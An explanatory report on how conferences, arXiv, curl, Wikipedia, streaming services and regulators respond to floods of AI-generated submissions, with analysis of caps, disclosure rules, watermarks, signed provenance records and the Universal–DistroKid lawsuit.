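Beginners who only want an app for themselves or their family have an easier option, since Apple lets them install it from Xcode for free. Those who want to release it to the public can appeal a rejection, but Apple doesn't publish how often these appeals succeed. It does publish figures for appeals against removals. In 2025 it received 26,305 of these and restored an app in 423 cases, or 1.6%. Apple says most of the apps involved were illegal or fraudulent. If so, as may well be the case, the figure is almost no help in judging how often appeals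 succeed for honest developers whom a reviewer misunderstood.

Apple could use records it already keeps to publish waiting times, rejections and successful appeals separately for first-time developers. These figures would show whether newcomers' apps account for most of the slowest tenth of reviews. If they do, Apple could reserve some reviewers for each developer's first app, so that a person with one submission doesn't queue behind someone with a hundred.

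## Papers, bug reports and encyclopedia articles: floods without royalties

Apple can hire more reviewers when more apps arrive, but conferences, free software projects and Wikipedia rely mostly on volunteers. They also have no royalties to withhold from people who submit generated work. Contributors want credit, a line on a CV or, occasionally, a cash reward. Even without royalties, submissions to several of them have doubled or tripled as AI has improved.

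| | What contributors want | Generated share |
|---|---|---|
| STOC, a computer science conference | A talk and credit for a result | Uncounted |
| arXiv, a site for research papers | A public, dated record of their work | Uncounted |
| curl, a free program | Credit, and until January 2026 cash | AI had some part in every recent security report, but the fully generated share is uncounted |
| English Wikipedia | An article on a subject they chose | A minority, about 5% of new articles in August 2024 |

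### STOC: explaining the paper on video

STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its committee of 99 researchers writes that AI now lets people solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee expects more papers than it can discuss properly, more mediocre papers, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

The public list of STOC submissions for 2027 had 1,665 papers in early November 2026, slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had forecast. The committee made that forecast after seeing two similar conferences grow by 50% and 66%. It had written that "STOC'25 and STOC'26 had ~800 submissions", which almost certainly means 800 each, since 50% growth from 800 gives the forecast's low end of 1,200. Submissions therefore roughly doubled.

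An author may appear on at most five papers. That limits extreme cases but does little to limit the total, since 333 people working alone could still submit 1,665 papers. ICLR, a much larger AI conference, set a limit of 20 papers per author for its 2027 edition and allowed only one from anyone who had never published at a major AI conference. It still received 60,000 submissions, up from 20,000 the year before.

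STOC has also stopped hiding authors' names from reviewers, and it now posts every submission publicly. A careless paper therefore stays attached to its author's name even if the committee rejects it. Showing reviewers the names disadvantages unknown authors, because reviewers may trust a famous professor's difficult proof and doubt a student's.

The video is the most unusual requirement. According to STOC's instructions, at least one author must appear on screen and spend 20 to 30 minutes explaining the problem, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A paper without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn.

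Someone who spent a year on a proof can explain it in an afternoon, but someone who got it from a model last week has to learn it first, and do the same for each additional paper. The committee's work is manageable, since watching every video would take about 700 hours, or seven hours per member, and members can skip the papers they have no doubts about.

An author could still read out a model-written script, and nobody can question a recording. A ten-minute call with two unexpected questions would be a better test, though arranging 1,665 of them would take a lot of work. The video may also count against people who understand their results well but stammer, speak little English or explain things badly. They can ask the committee chair for an exception.

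The committee will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the talks help, but the submission list offers a clue. If many papers disappeared from it after the video deadline, some authors were probably unable or unwilling to explain their work, though others will have withdrawn for ordinary reasons.

### arXiv: fewer papers per person

arXiv is the largest server for preprints, the papers that researchers post before peer review or without it. Its cap on individual submissions has sharpened a debate about how to protect the scientific literature, according to Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*. Volunteer moderators check whether a paper is on topic and looks like research, but they don't referee it.

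Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026. arXiv permits authors to use AI and gives no count of generated papers, so the growth doesn't show how many of the submissions were AI-generated.

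arXiv has tightened its rules four times in a year.

| Date | Rule | What it makes costly | Who may lose out unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A journal or conference must accept a computer science review or position paper first | Papers without new results | People with a timely argument, who may wait months |
| January 2026 | A university email address alone no longer qualifies a new author | New identities | Researchers without contacts |
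| 2026 | A one-year ban for clear evidence of unchecked AI text | Carelessness | Co-authors who trusted a colleague |
| October 2026 | Two submissions a month per person | Volume | Unusually productive researchers |

*Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's announcement of the rule, requires papers that survey a field or argue for a view to have completed peer review. arXiv said AI had made such papers "fast and easy to write", according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying that many of those it received were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The rule saves arXiv's moderators time by moving the work to journals and conferences, where reviewers are usually unpaid too.

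Under the January rule, a new author must either have co-authored an earlier arXiv paper in the field or find an established author to endorse them. The endorser should know the person or look at the paper, but doesn't have to check that it is correct. Most doctoral students can get an endorsement with one email to a supervisor, but an amateur or a scientist at a small company may have nobody to ask.

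arXiv's one-year ban applies to mistakes that a careful author would have caught, such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's remarks to the user left in the text. After the ban, the author's new papers must pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv will accept them. The standard of evidence is sensible, because a moderator can look up a reference in a minute without deciding whether a paragraph sounds artificial. But it only catches careless people, since an author who spends ten minutes deleting false references can still submit a worthless paper.

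Submissions kept growing despite these measures, reaching a record in September 2026, almost a year after arXiv introduced its rule on reviews and position papers. That rule covers only some computer science papers, so total submissions could have grown even if it worked as arXiv intended.

The October cap of two submissions a month applies to everyone. 闻乐 (2026) explains that rejected papers count towards it, since moderators have spent time on them. A limit of three papers under review at once has applied since 2024. arXiv was also receiving thin papers and "salami" papers, in which authors slice one study into several. The cap discourages slicing, because it gives authors a reason to put a whole study into one submission.

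The two-paper cap can't reduce the total much unless many people were exceeding it. About 20,000 people submitting two papers each would produce September's total of about 40,000 without breaking the rule. If 2,000 people had each been submitting five, the cap would remove 6,000 papers, or 15% of the total.

With AI tools and automated laboratories, a scientist can go from a question to a result in days. Avasthi (2026) considers this human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results, and objects that arXiv's cap limits the amount of science it publishes to what its volunteers have time for. This is a fair description of the cap, and Boboris in effect concedes it by calling the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

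The cap also conflicts with STOC's rules, which required authors to submit each paper to arXiv before the conference's deadline of 2 November. Someone with five papers of their own who started submitting in October could send arXiv two that month and two more on 1 or 2 November, but could not submit the fifth in time. Researchers with co-authors could presumably divide the submissions among themselves, so people who work alone are the most likely to be affected.

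### curl: when the reports were mostly wrong

curl is a free program that moves data across the internet. Phones, cars and televisions contain perhaps thirty billion copies of it. Anyone can report a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and a security team of seven has to work out whether it is real. From 2019 the project paid for genuine ones through the website HackerOne. By mid-2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them, about $1,100 each.

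In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, describes how that arrangement began to fail. He estimated that about 20% of reports in the first half of 2025 were "AI slop" and only about 5% described a genuine vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour, and sometimes up to three hours. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 person-hours reading twenty reports to find one genuine vulnerability. Some members had only three hours a week for curl.

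Stenberg tried several remedies before he ended the payments. The news site LWN reports that he added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting they had used it. Banned reporters could return the next day with a new account. Publishing the bad reports to embarrass the people who sent them helped a little. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation score for invalid reports, but new users have no score worth protecting.

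Reputation deters bad work only when it is hard to replace. If *R* is the value of a person's reputation and *k* is the cost of starting again under a new identity, a penalty can take away at most

loss = the smaller of R and k

A banned HackerOne user can return under a new name in a few minutes, so even a permanent ban has almost no effect. STOC authors use their real names on papers they hope will get them jobs, and changing names would mean giving up their earlier work. arXiv's endorsement rule makes it harder for banned authors to return under a new name, because they need someone to vouch for them. ICLR's limit of one paper for newcomers makes a new identity less useful. Both rules treat honest beginners much like returning offenders, because both arrive without a record.

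Stenberg considered charging reporters a fee, refunded if they were right, but thought this would be hostile for an open project. curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. In a post called *curl security moves again*, Stenberg wrote that the number of reports then fell substantially. The project had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so some people may not have found the new address. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

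### curl: when the reports were mostly right

The reports came back in larger numbers, and they were much better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, about the same as in 2024. By May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The last two columns below follow from those figures.

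| Period | Reports a week | Confirmed | Vulnerabilities found a month | Minimum checking time a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.6 | About 15% | 1 | 2.4 hours |
| First half of 2025 | 2 | About 5% | 0.4 | 3 hours |
| Spring 2026 | 7 | 15–16% | 5 | 10.5 hours |

Ending the bounty can't be the main reason for the improvement. When Stenberg asked other projects on social media, people from more than twenty of them, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend, and those projects hadn't all dropped a reward that month. Better models are a more likely explanation, though losing the people who only wanted money may have helped curl too. The return of the reports also shows that many people will send them without pay. Stenberg had feared that some skilled professionals would stop looking at curl without rewards, and nobody can count the vulnerabilities they would have found.

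The better reports added to the curl team's workload. The team can simply close a false report, but a correct one needs a fix, an investigation of when the problem began and a public advisory. Stenberg was already working 50-hour weeks and wrote in May that he might have to cut down. In music, by contrast, a generated song that nobody plays takes up very little of anyone's time, and one that people enjoy doesn't create work for Deezer's staff.

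Over 90% of reports to curl are of low or medium severity, and by May 2026 nobody had found a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the team can't simply ignore the minor ones, because the international catalogue of vulnerabilities has an appeals process and someone else would list them. Since 26 October, curl has therefore handled low and medium reports in public, so that outsiders can help to assess and fix them. This also lets attackers read about the flaws slightly earlier, a drawback for curl's users that Stenberg accepts.

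curl also limits each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed changes to the code), whether or not they used AI. Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026 gives the reason. Proposals made with AI had risen steeply, and he suspected that some people didn't understand the changes their agents had written. This kind of cap adjusts itself to the quality of the work:

changes a week = open changes allowed ÷ weeks each one takes

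A contributor whose changes take two days to approve can get seven approved in a week, while a contributor whose changes need two weeks of questions gets one approved. Under arXiv's monthly limit, by contrast, a careful author with three finished papers has to wait as long as a careless one.

### Wikipedia: deleting what nobody checked

Wikipedia's volunteers normally discuss an article for a week before deleting it. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete a generated article at once if it shows that no human reviewed it. Editors look for a few particular signs:

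- text that the chatbot meant for its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article" or a note about when its training ended
- references to books, papers or web pages that don't exist
- real references that have nothing to do with the subject

Some invented references are easy to catch with arithmetic. When the digits of a book's 13-digit ISBN are multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, the results must add up to a multiple of 10. A model that makes up the last digit at random has a one in ten chance of getting it right. If an article contains three such ISBNs, the chance that all three pass is one in a thousand. A single failure proves little, though, because a human who mistypes one digit will also break the rule.

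Editors also keep a long public list of weaker signs. Generated articles tend to exaggerate their subject's importance and praise it like a brochure, and they often use chatbot formatting instead of Wikipedia's own markup. These signs aren't enough for immediate deletion, since people write like that too, but they help editors decide which articles to read closely.

In March 2026, the English edition went further and banned editors from using language models to write or rewrite article text. Editors may still use one to make basic corrections to their own writing, or to produce a first draft of a translation if they know both languages well enough to check it. The policy warns against punishing anyone for writing style alone.

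The best measurement predates both rules, so it can't show what they have changed. In 2024, the researcher Creston Brooks and two colleagues tested almost 3,000 new English articles with detectors set to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. The detectors flagged about 5% of those created in August 2024. Allowing for false alarms, perhaps 4% were AI-generated, a far smaller share than in music, though it may well have risen since.

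The deletion rule penalizes editors who don't check AI text, while the 2026 policy makes using AI an offence in itself. The policy is most likely to hurt people who know a subject well but write poor English. Someone from Senegal who could add a good article on a local river may need more help than the "basic corrections" it allows. Administrators can easily restore a wrongly deleted page, but a newcomer whose first article vanishes within an hour may leave without asking them to.

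### Good submissions made with AI

Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, argues that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it. He is answering people who dislike AI and often tell him to ignore the slop. curl had received hundreds of reports over the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent, so a rule against AI would have meant rejecting all of them, including the genuine ones.

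Such a rule would have helped little even in 2025. Out of 100 reports, about 20 were recognisable slop and five were genuine. Most of the bad reports either came from people or looked as if they did, so throwing out all 20 unread would have raised the genuine share only from 5% to 6.25% (5 of the remaining 80).

The security company Aisle shows how good AI-assisted work can be. According to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026), its engineers used AI tools to find flaws that led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person has ever found. Skilled people at Aisle backed up the findings, and its employees wrote dozens of changes to curl's code themselves.

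An automated scan by the AI company Anthropic was less useful, though most of what it found was real. In November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The results appear in Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

So 41 of the 45 pointed to a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as one, which partly explains the low figure. The fix suggested in the last finding would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg calls the problems in the scan more theoretical than the ones users report, because AI tends to find bugs that nobody has run into. He thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

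The two sources differ mainly in how much work someone did before the report reached curl. Aisle's people checked their findings and often supplied the fix, while the scan left nearly all of the sorting to the team. The team can't judge whether these reports were worth its time by their origin or accuracy. A rule could require the earlier work directly, for example by asking for a short summary in the reporter's own words, which Stenberg already recommends, and an explanation of who could be harmed.

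Whether a text was AI-generated is a more useful clue on Wikipedia, where checking an article takes much longer than generating one. At five minutes per reference, an editor needs 100 minutes to verify an article with 20 references, while a model can produce another in seconds. It therefore makes sense for editors to be more suspicious of articles that look generated and check them sooner, but they still have to check the references to know whether an article is accurate.

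In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants mathematics journals and conferences to require authors to state in detail how they used AI. curl's experience suggests that people lie when asked for such disclosures, but its reporters were often strangers who expected a rejection if they told the truth. STOC accepts AI-assisted papers and requires authors to disclose substantial use, so they risk much less by answering honestly. Kretschmer discloses using a model to find and check facts for the essay, so readers can decide which parts to examine more closely.

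If a model proves an important theorem but the person who submits it can't explain the proof, STOC's committee could still reject the paper because of the talk alone. That is reasonable for a conference where people come to question the speaker. STOC also requires every paper to go to arXiv first, so other researchers may be able to read and use the result anyway.

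## Rules for generators, distributors and labelling

STOC receives papers directly from researchers and can set its own conditions, whereas a musician's distributor sends one file to dozens of streaming services, which each decide separately what to do with it. In December 2026, YouTube announced that it would stop paying subscription royalties on fully AI-generated songs. Deezer labels such songs and doesn't recommend them, and Tidal plans to delete them.

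Many of these songs pass through the same two companies before reaching the services. *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (Boles, 2026) reports that the Streaming Integrity Initiative examined 1,551 AI-made tracks submitted to its charts in early 2026. Suno generated 90.4% of them and DistroKid distributed 75.8%, so at least 66% must have passed through both. These tracks aren't a random sample of generated music. Still, if Suno or DistroKid applied a rule, the rule and any errors it caused would affect every service at once.

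### How a watermark works

An audio watermark is a faint pattern that a generator adds to a song. A simple version works like this:

1. The generator's maker chooses a secret pattern, a long list of values w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each either +1 or −1 at random.
2. The generator adds a very quiet copy of the pattern to the finished song, so each value xᵢ of the sound wave becomes xᵢ + a·wᵢ.
3. To test a file, the detector multiplies each of its values yᵢ by the matching pattern value and averages the results.

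average = (1/n) Σ yᵢ·wᵢ

The average is close to 0 in an unmarked song, where the positive and negative products nearly cancel, and close to *a* in a marked song, because wᵢ·wᵢ is always 1. The random error is about σ/√n, where σ is the typical size of the music's own values and n is the number of values. Thirty seconds at CD quality contain about 1.3 million values, so a pattern only a hundredth as strong as the music produces an average more than 11 times the random error.

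If the detector flags a file only when the average exceeds six times the random error, it will wrongly flag about one unmarked song in a billion. Unlike with any detector that looks for accidental traces, the maker can calculate this false-positive rate in advance, and it is the same for folk and techno because the pattern is random.

Speeding the song up by 1% breaks the simple version, because the file is out of step with the pattern after a hundred values. Commercial watermarks use neural networks trained to make the mark survive speed changes, compression and noise, but re-encoding the song with another neural network can still remove it. Removing the mark may not help the uploader on Deezer, since the second network can leave its own evenly spaced peaks. Someone who works out how to add the mark could put it on a rival's human-made recording to get the recording banned.

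### How a signed record works

C2PA, a standard from a coalition that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, attaches a record of a file's origin to the file itself.

1. The generator writes a short record stating which software made the file, when, and that a model generated it.
2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and includes it in the record.
3. It signs the record with a private key that nobody else has, and attaches it to the file.
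4. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash.

Forging such a record requires the private key, but losing one requires no skill at all.

| What someone does to a generated song | Watermark | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Converts it to another format | Usually survives | Lost unless the software carries it over |
| Mixes it with a human guitar part | Often survives | Lost unless the mixing software supports it |
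| Records it while it plays | May survive | Lost |
| Re-encodes it with a neural network | Often lost | Lost |

A missing record reveals almost nothing about a song's origin. Records and watermarks work better together, because a watermark can point to a stored copy of a lost record.

Neither solves the problem of partly generated music. If a songwriter plays guitar and uses Suno to generate the lead vocal, the finished mix may contain a watermark, even though Tidal's ban exempts the song. A service that treated every watermark as proof of full generation would penalize musicians for songs its rules allow.

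### The Suno and Udio deals

The first limits on music generators came from lawsuits. The three major record companies sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and with Warner in November (Music Business Worldwide, *Udio seeks dismissal of indie artists’ copyright lawsuit over jurisdiction*). After the Universal settlement, Udio gave users 48 hours to download their songs, then ended downloads (LexisNexis, *AI song generator Udio offers brief window for downloads after Universal settlement*). Sony was still suing Udio in April 2026, when a judge refused to dismiss part of its case (Bloomberg Law, *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

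Suno settled with Warner in November 2025 and kept downloads, with limits to be set later. Under Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026), from 3 September 2026 free users can download seven songs in total, Pro subscribers 20 a month and Premier subscribers 60 a month. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* points out that this is slightly more generous than Warner's announcement, which had said free users would get no downloads.

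The limits had taken effect by 9 September, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). That day Suno launched models developed with Warner, Believe (which owns the distributor TuneCore) and the music company BMG. It also retired its earlier models, which *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports was part of the Warner settlement.

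In theory, the caps make mass uploading far more expensive. Suno's monthly credits used to cover roughly 500 songs on Pro and 2,000 on Premier. The last column assumes 0.3 cents per play, roughly what Michael Smith's fake streams earned.

| Plan | Songs a month | Cost per song | Plays needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro at $10, before | 500 | 2 cents | 7 |
| Pro at $10, now | 20 | 50 cents | 167 |
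| Premier at $30, before | 2,000 | 1.5 cents | 5 |
| Premier at $30, now | 60 | 50 cents | 167 |

However, Premier subscribers, who pay $30 a month, can still download without limit from Suno Studio, the company's editing software. They may be able to export as many songs as before, though it takes a few more clicks. Suno also sells additional downloads.

The caps wouldn't reduce the total much even without these exceptions, because they can restrain a few people who upload thousands of songs but not a large number of people who upload ten each. Suno has more than 2 million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). If each downloaded 20 songs a month, that would be 1.3 million songs a day, about 15 times the number of generated tracks Deezer receives.

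Uploads of generated tracks show no sign of falling yet. Deezer still reported nearly 90,000 a day in October, and Tidal's worst day came on 6 November, two months after the caps began. But Suno had announced the caps on 10 August, which gave its users 24 days to save their libraries, and some may still be uploading songs they saved then. A service whose detector can tell Suno's versions apart could check how many new uploads come from the retired models.

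Suno's new terms let the company add a watermark showing which plan a song came from and whether the user downloaded it legitimately. Free users have no right to sell their songs, and the terms forbid recording a song as it plays. The watermark may be more useful than the caps, because a distributor able to read it could refuse songs from free accounts without judging how much of a song is human-made.

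Musicians may not gain from the licensing. The American Federation of Musicians has sued Universal over licensing recordings to Udio, and Universal responds that its contract with the union doesn't set a rate for AI training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit*.

### Universal Music against DistroKid

DistroKid says it delivers about 40% of new music released worldwide. Universal sued the company in Delaware federal court on 15 September 2026, calling it an "AI-slop pipeline", according to Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*.

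In its complaint, Universal accuses DistroKid of copyright infringement and deceptive practice. It alleges that DistroKid distributed sped-up and slowed-down copies of Universal's recordings, and kept sending tracks to other services after acknowledging that it lacked the rights. It also alleges that DistroKid presents itself as an ally against AI slop and stream manipulation while flooding the services with both. Houghton (2026), in *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft*, describes the music in question as undisclosed AI music, and Universal says the suit isn't about songs clearly labelled as AI.

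The complaint lists 1,000 recordings. Damages of $750 to $150,000 for each would come to between $750,000 and $150 million.

On 4 December, DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that Universal identified only five instances, out of tens of millions of recordings, in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that services hadn't flagged. That argument may matter more later in the case, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would be illegal.

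DistroKid also says that it charges a flat fee, so extra uploads earn it nothing. It does earn a fee from each new account, though, and because that fee covers unlimited uploads, releasing a thousand songs is cheap.

It also argues, according to Boles, that fake plays would benefit Universal, which has roughly 35% of the market, more than they would benefit any distributor. In a shared royalty pool, this is true only if the fake plays are of Universal's own songs. If someone adds 10 million fake plays of other music to 200 million real plays, Universal's share of a $1 million pool falls from $350,000 to about $333,000.

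The outcome of Universal's case against DistroKid may not settle much about generated music. The infringement claim doesn't apply to a song that copies nobody's recording. The complaint about AI slop depends on what DistroKid said about its own screening, so another distributor could avoid the same accusation by promising less.

The infringement claim comes after a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that shielded the internet provider Cox from liability for its subscribers' piracy. Music Business Worldwide's *Copyright lawsuit against Meta over Eminem songs to proceed* reports that a judge who repeatedly cited Cox let a direct infringement claim continue but found too little support for the allegation that Meta benefited financially. A distributor does more than an internet provider, since it delivers each file to stores under contract. But if Universal has to prove that DistroKid profited from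 infringing uploads, the flat fee could help DistroKid considerably.

If the judge lets the case proceed, Universal's lawyers can demand DistroKid's takedown records and detection tools. If the judge dismisses it, other distributors will probably treat the dismissal as a limit on what record companies can demand of them. Universal has until 15 January 2027 to respond, and DistroKid has until 5 February to answer. In a separate court, Universal and Sony have asked for an order making DistroKid reveal how much AI music it handles, for use in their case against Suno (Houghton, *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*, 2026). Universal's earlier suit against Believe gives little guidance because the two sides ended it in April 2026 without publishing terms (Bloomberg Law, *Universal Music Ends Copyright Suit Against French Label Believe*, 2026).

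### Screening at the distributor

The suit seems to have changed DistroKid's behaviour before any ruling. By October it was removing tracks aggressively, including songs by musicians who said they had done nothing wrong, according to Houghton (2026), in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*. Digital Music News asked how many of the uploads weren't AI at all (Smith (2026), in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit*), but DistroKid has published no count.

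A distributor's mistake harms a musician more than a streaming service's, because the song disappears everywhere. Suppose ten services use different detectors, each of which wrongly flags 1% of human songs, and their mistakes are independent. At least one service will wrongly flag about 10% of human songs (1 − 0.99¹⁰), but practically no song will be wrongly flagged by all ten. If one distributor screens for all ten services with an equally accurate detector, it will wrongly flag only 1% of human songs, but those songs won't reach any of the services.

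Deezer receives about 95,000 human tracks a day. If DistroKid delivers 40% of them, a false positive rate of 0.01% would block about four human songs a day, and a rate of 1% would block 380.

Sharing information about fraud is a better use of a distributor's position. DistroKid was a founding member of the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, through which distributors and streaming services exchange information about suspected manipulation. This would have helped against Michael Smith, who went on dealing with other distributors after the first warned him twice in 2018. But sharing information also makes a false accusation much harder to escape. Every distributor could refuse a musician whose promotion company secretly used bots, so a shared list should at least record the evidence and let the accused person respond to it.

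### The European Union's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generators to mark their output in a form software can read and to provide a way to detect the mark. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December, as Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. Suno launched its new models between the two dates, so it was debatable which date applied to them, but the duty now covers both old and new systems. Songs published before the rules applied do not have to be labelled retroactively, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

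The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what the marking duty covers. Songs, book covers and the text of novels need marks, but source code and icon-sized graphics are exempt, so a generated app could reach a store with its code and icon unmarked. AI translations are also exempt, though Amazon requires authors to declare them.

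The guidelines cover even partly AI-generated content, so their threshold is very different from Tidal's. Tidal can't decide whether to delete a song based only on a mark that satisfies EU law.

Uploaders have a much narrower duty. Those who use AI professionally must visibly disclose deepfakes and generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Greenberg Traurig explains that, under the draft guidelines, content resembling a real person needs a label even if nobody meant to deceive. A clone of a famous singer's voice is therefore covered, but an invented singer probably isn't. The text rule doesn't cover novels, but it might cover a guide to edible mushrooms, unless a person has reviewed the guide and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

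Streaming services and bookshops that only distribute other people's work have no marking duty under Article 50. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve existing marks, but Spotify, for example, could ignore Suno's watermark without breaching the article.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). For Suno, whose annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million by February, €15 million is the higher figure. The Commission announced a voluntary code in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code asks for several layers of marking, which is sensible because each layer is easily lost. Regulators may treat following the code as a reason to lower a fine, according to Reed Smith.

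### China and California

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms far more to do. Generators must add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, where the public might be misled, one that people can notice. For audio, this can be a spoken notice, a rhythmic signal or a message on the screen. Users must declare generated content when they post it. The platform then checks the file:

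- If the metadata identifies it as generated, the platform tells the audience so.
- If only the uploader's declaration does, the platform labels it as possibly generated.
- If neither does but the platform finds other traces, it labels the file as suspected.

Unlike a single badge, these grades show the audience how strong the evidence is. But a human musician can still get the "suspected" label solely because a detector flagged their music. App stores must ask whether an app offers AI generation, not whether AI wrote the app. The measures also forbid removing or forging labels, but they set no fines of their own and leave penalties to existing laws.

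California's AI Transparency Act applies to AI generators with more than a million monthly users. From 2 August 2026, a start date set by an amendment signed in October 2025, they must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool. The Act doesn't cover text. From January 2027, large platforms must check for standard provenance records, show users what they find and not knowingly remove them. The law defines these platforms as social media, file-sharing, mass-messaging and search services with more than 2 million monthly users. YouTube easily meets this definition, but it is less clear that Spotify does.

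| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully generated song | Generator marks it | Generator marks it, platform labels it | Generator marks it |
| Book cover | Generator marks it | Generator marks it, platform labels it | Generator marks it |
| Text of a novel | Generator marks it | Generator marks it, platform labels it | Not covered |
| App's code | Exempt | Not among the listed types | Not covered |
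| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Under existing laws | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |

A company that neglected one Californian duty for a whole year would owe about $1.8 million. For Suno that is roughly two days' revenue.

### Open models

Anyone can download an open-weight music model such as YuE or ACE-Step, run it on their own computer and delete any code that adds a watermark. The Commission's guidelines cover complete open-source systems. They don't cover models published on their own, though they encourage the makers to add marks. California goes further by barring sites that host generators from knowingly offering any that lack the required disclosures from January 2027, but this won't affect copies people already have.

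Suno made 94% of Tidal's tagged tracks, so supporters of marking can argue that nearly everything now comes from one generator. That figure may overstate Suno's share, because detectors mostly find the kinds of output they were trained to detect. The people who upload the most also have the most reason to switch to an open model. Suppose 90 people upload one song each and ten people upload 100 each. If only those ten switch to a model that leaves no mark, marks still cover 90% of the uploaders but just 8% of the songs.

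But detector makers can generate as many examples as they like from an open model, and can work out from its published design where the peaks should fall. An uploader who leaves Suno for an open model to escape the watermark could therefore be easier for Deezer to catch, at least until they alter the sound.

### Honest users and gatekeepers

Marks that identify AI output remain mainly on the work of people who don't try to remove them. Boles (2026), in *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*, cites a survey by the distributor Ditto Music in which 47% of more than 5,000 independent artists used AI somewhere in their process. Many of them may never have generated a whole song, but a watermark in one backing vocal could cost them royalties if a service takes it as proof that they did. A service can reduce this harm by asking the musician how the song was made when it finds a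 mark.

Under the Commission's guidelines, marks should describe how content was made but not who made it. This prevents watermarks from being used to track people, but it also means that a mark can't reveal that a thousand songs came from one account, so fraud investigators still have to trace plays and payments.

Placing duties on a few companies also gives them power over who may publish. Universal owns the distributors CD Baby, FUGA and Soundrop, licenses music to Udio, and is suing both Suno and DistroKid. DistroKid says Universal is trying "to hobble" a competitor. Even if that is wrong, Universal's distributors could afford expensive screening more easily than a small independent distributor could. Believe is in a similar position because it is a partner of Suno and owns a distributor that decides which Suno songs to accept.

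Competition between distributors offers some protection, because a musician whom DistroKid rejects can try another company. This doesn't help if the others use the same detector or list of banned people. Courts or regulators that make distributors responsible for screening could require them to publish how many human songs they wrongly remove and to let someone outside the company hear appeals. Otherwise, distributors will remove too many songs, because they face damages of up to $150,000 for a song they wrongly keep and lose only a small annual fee for one they wrongly remove.
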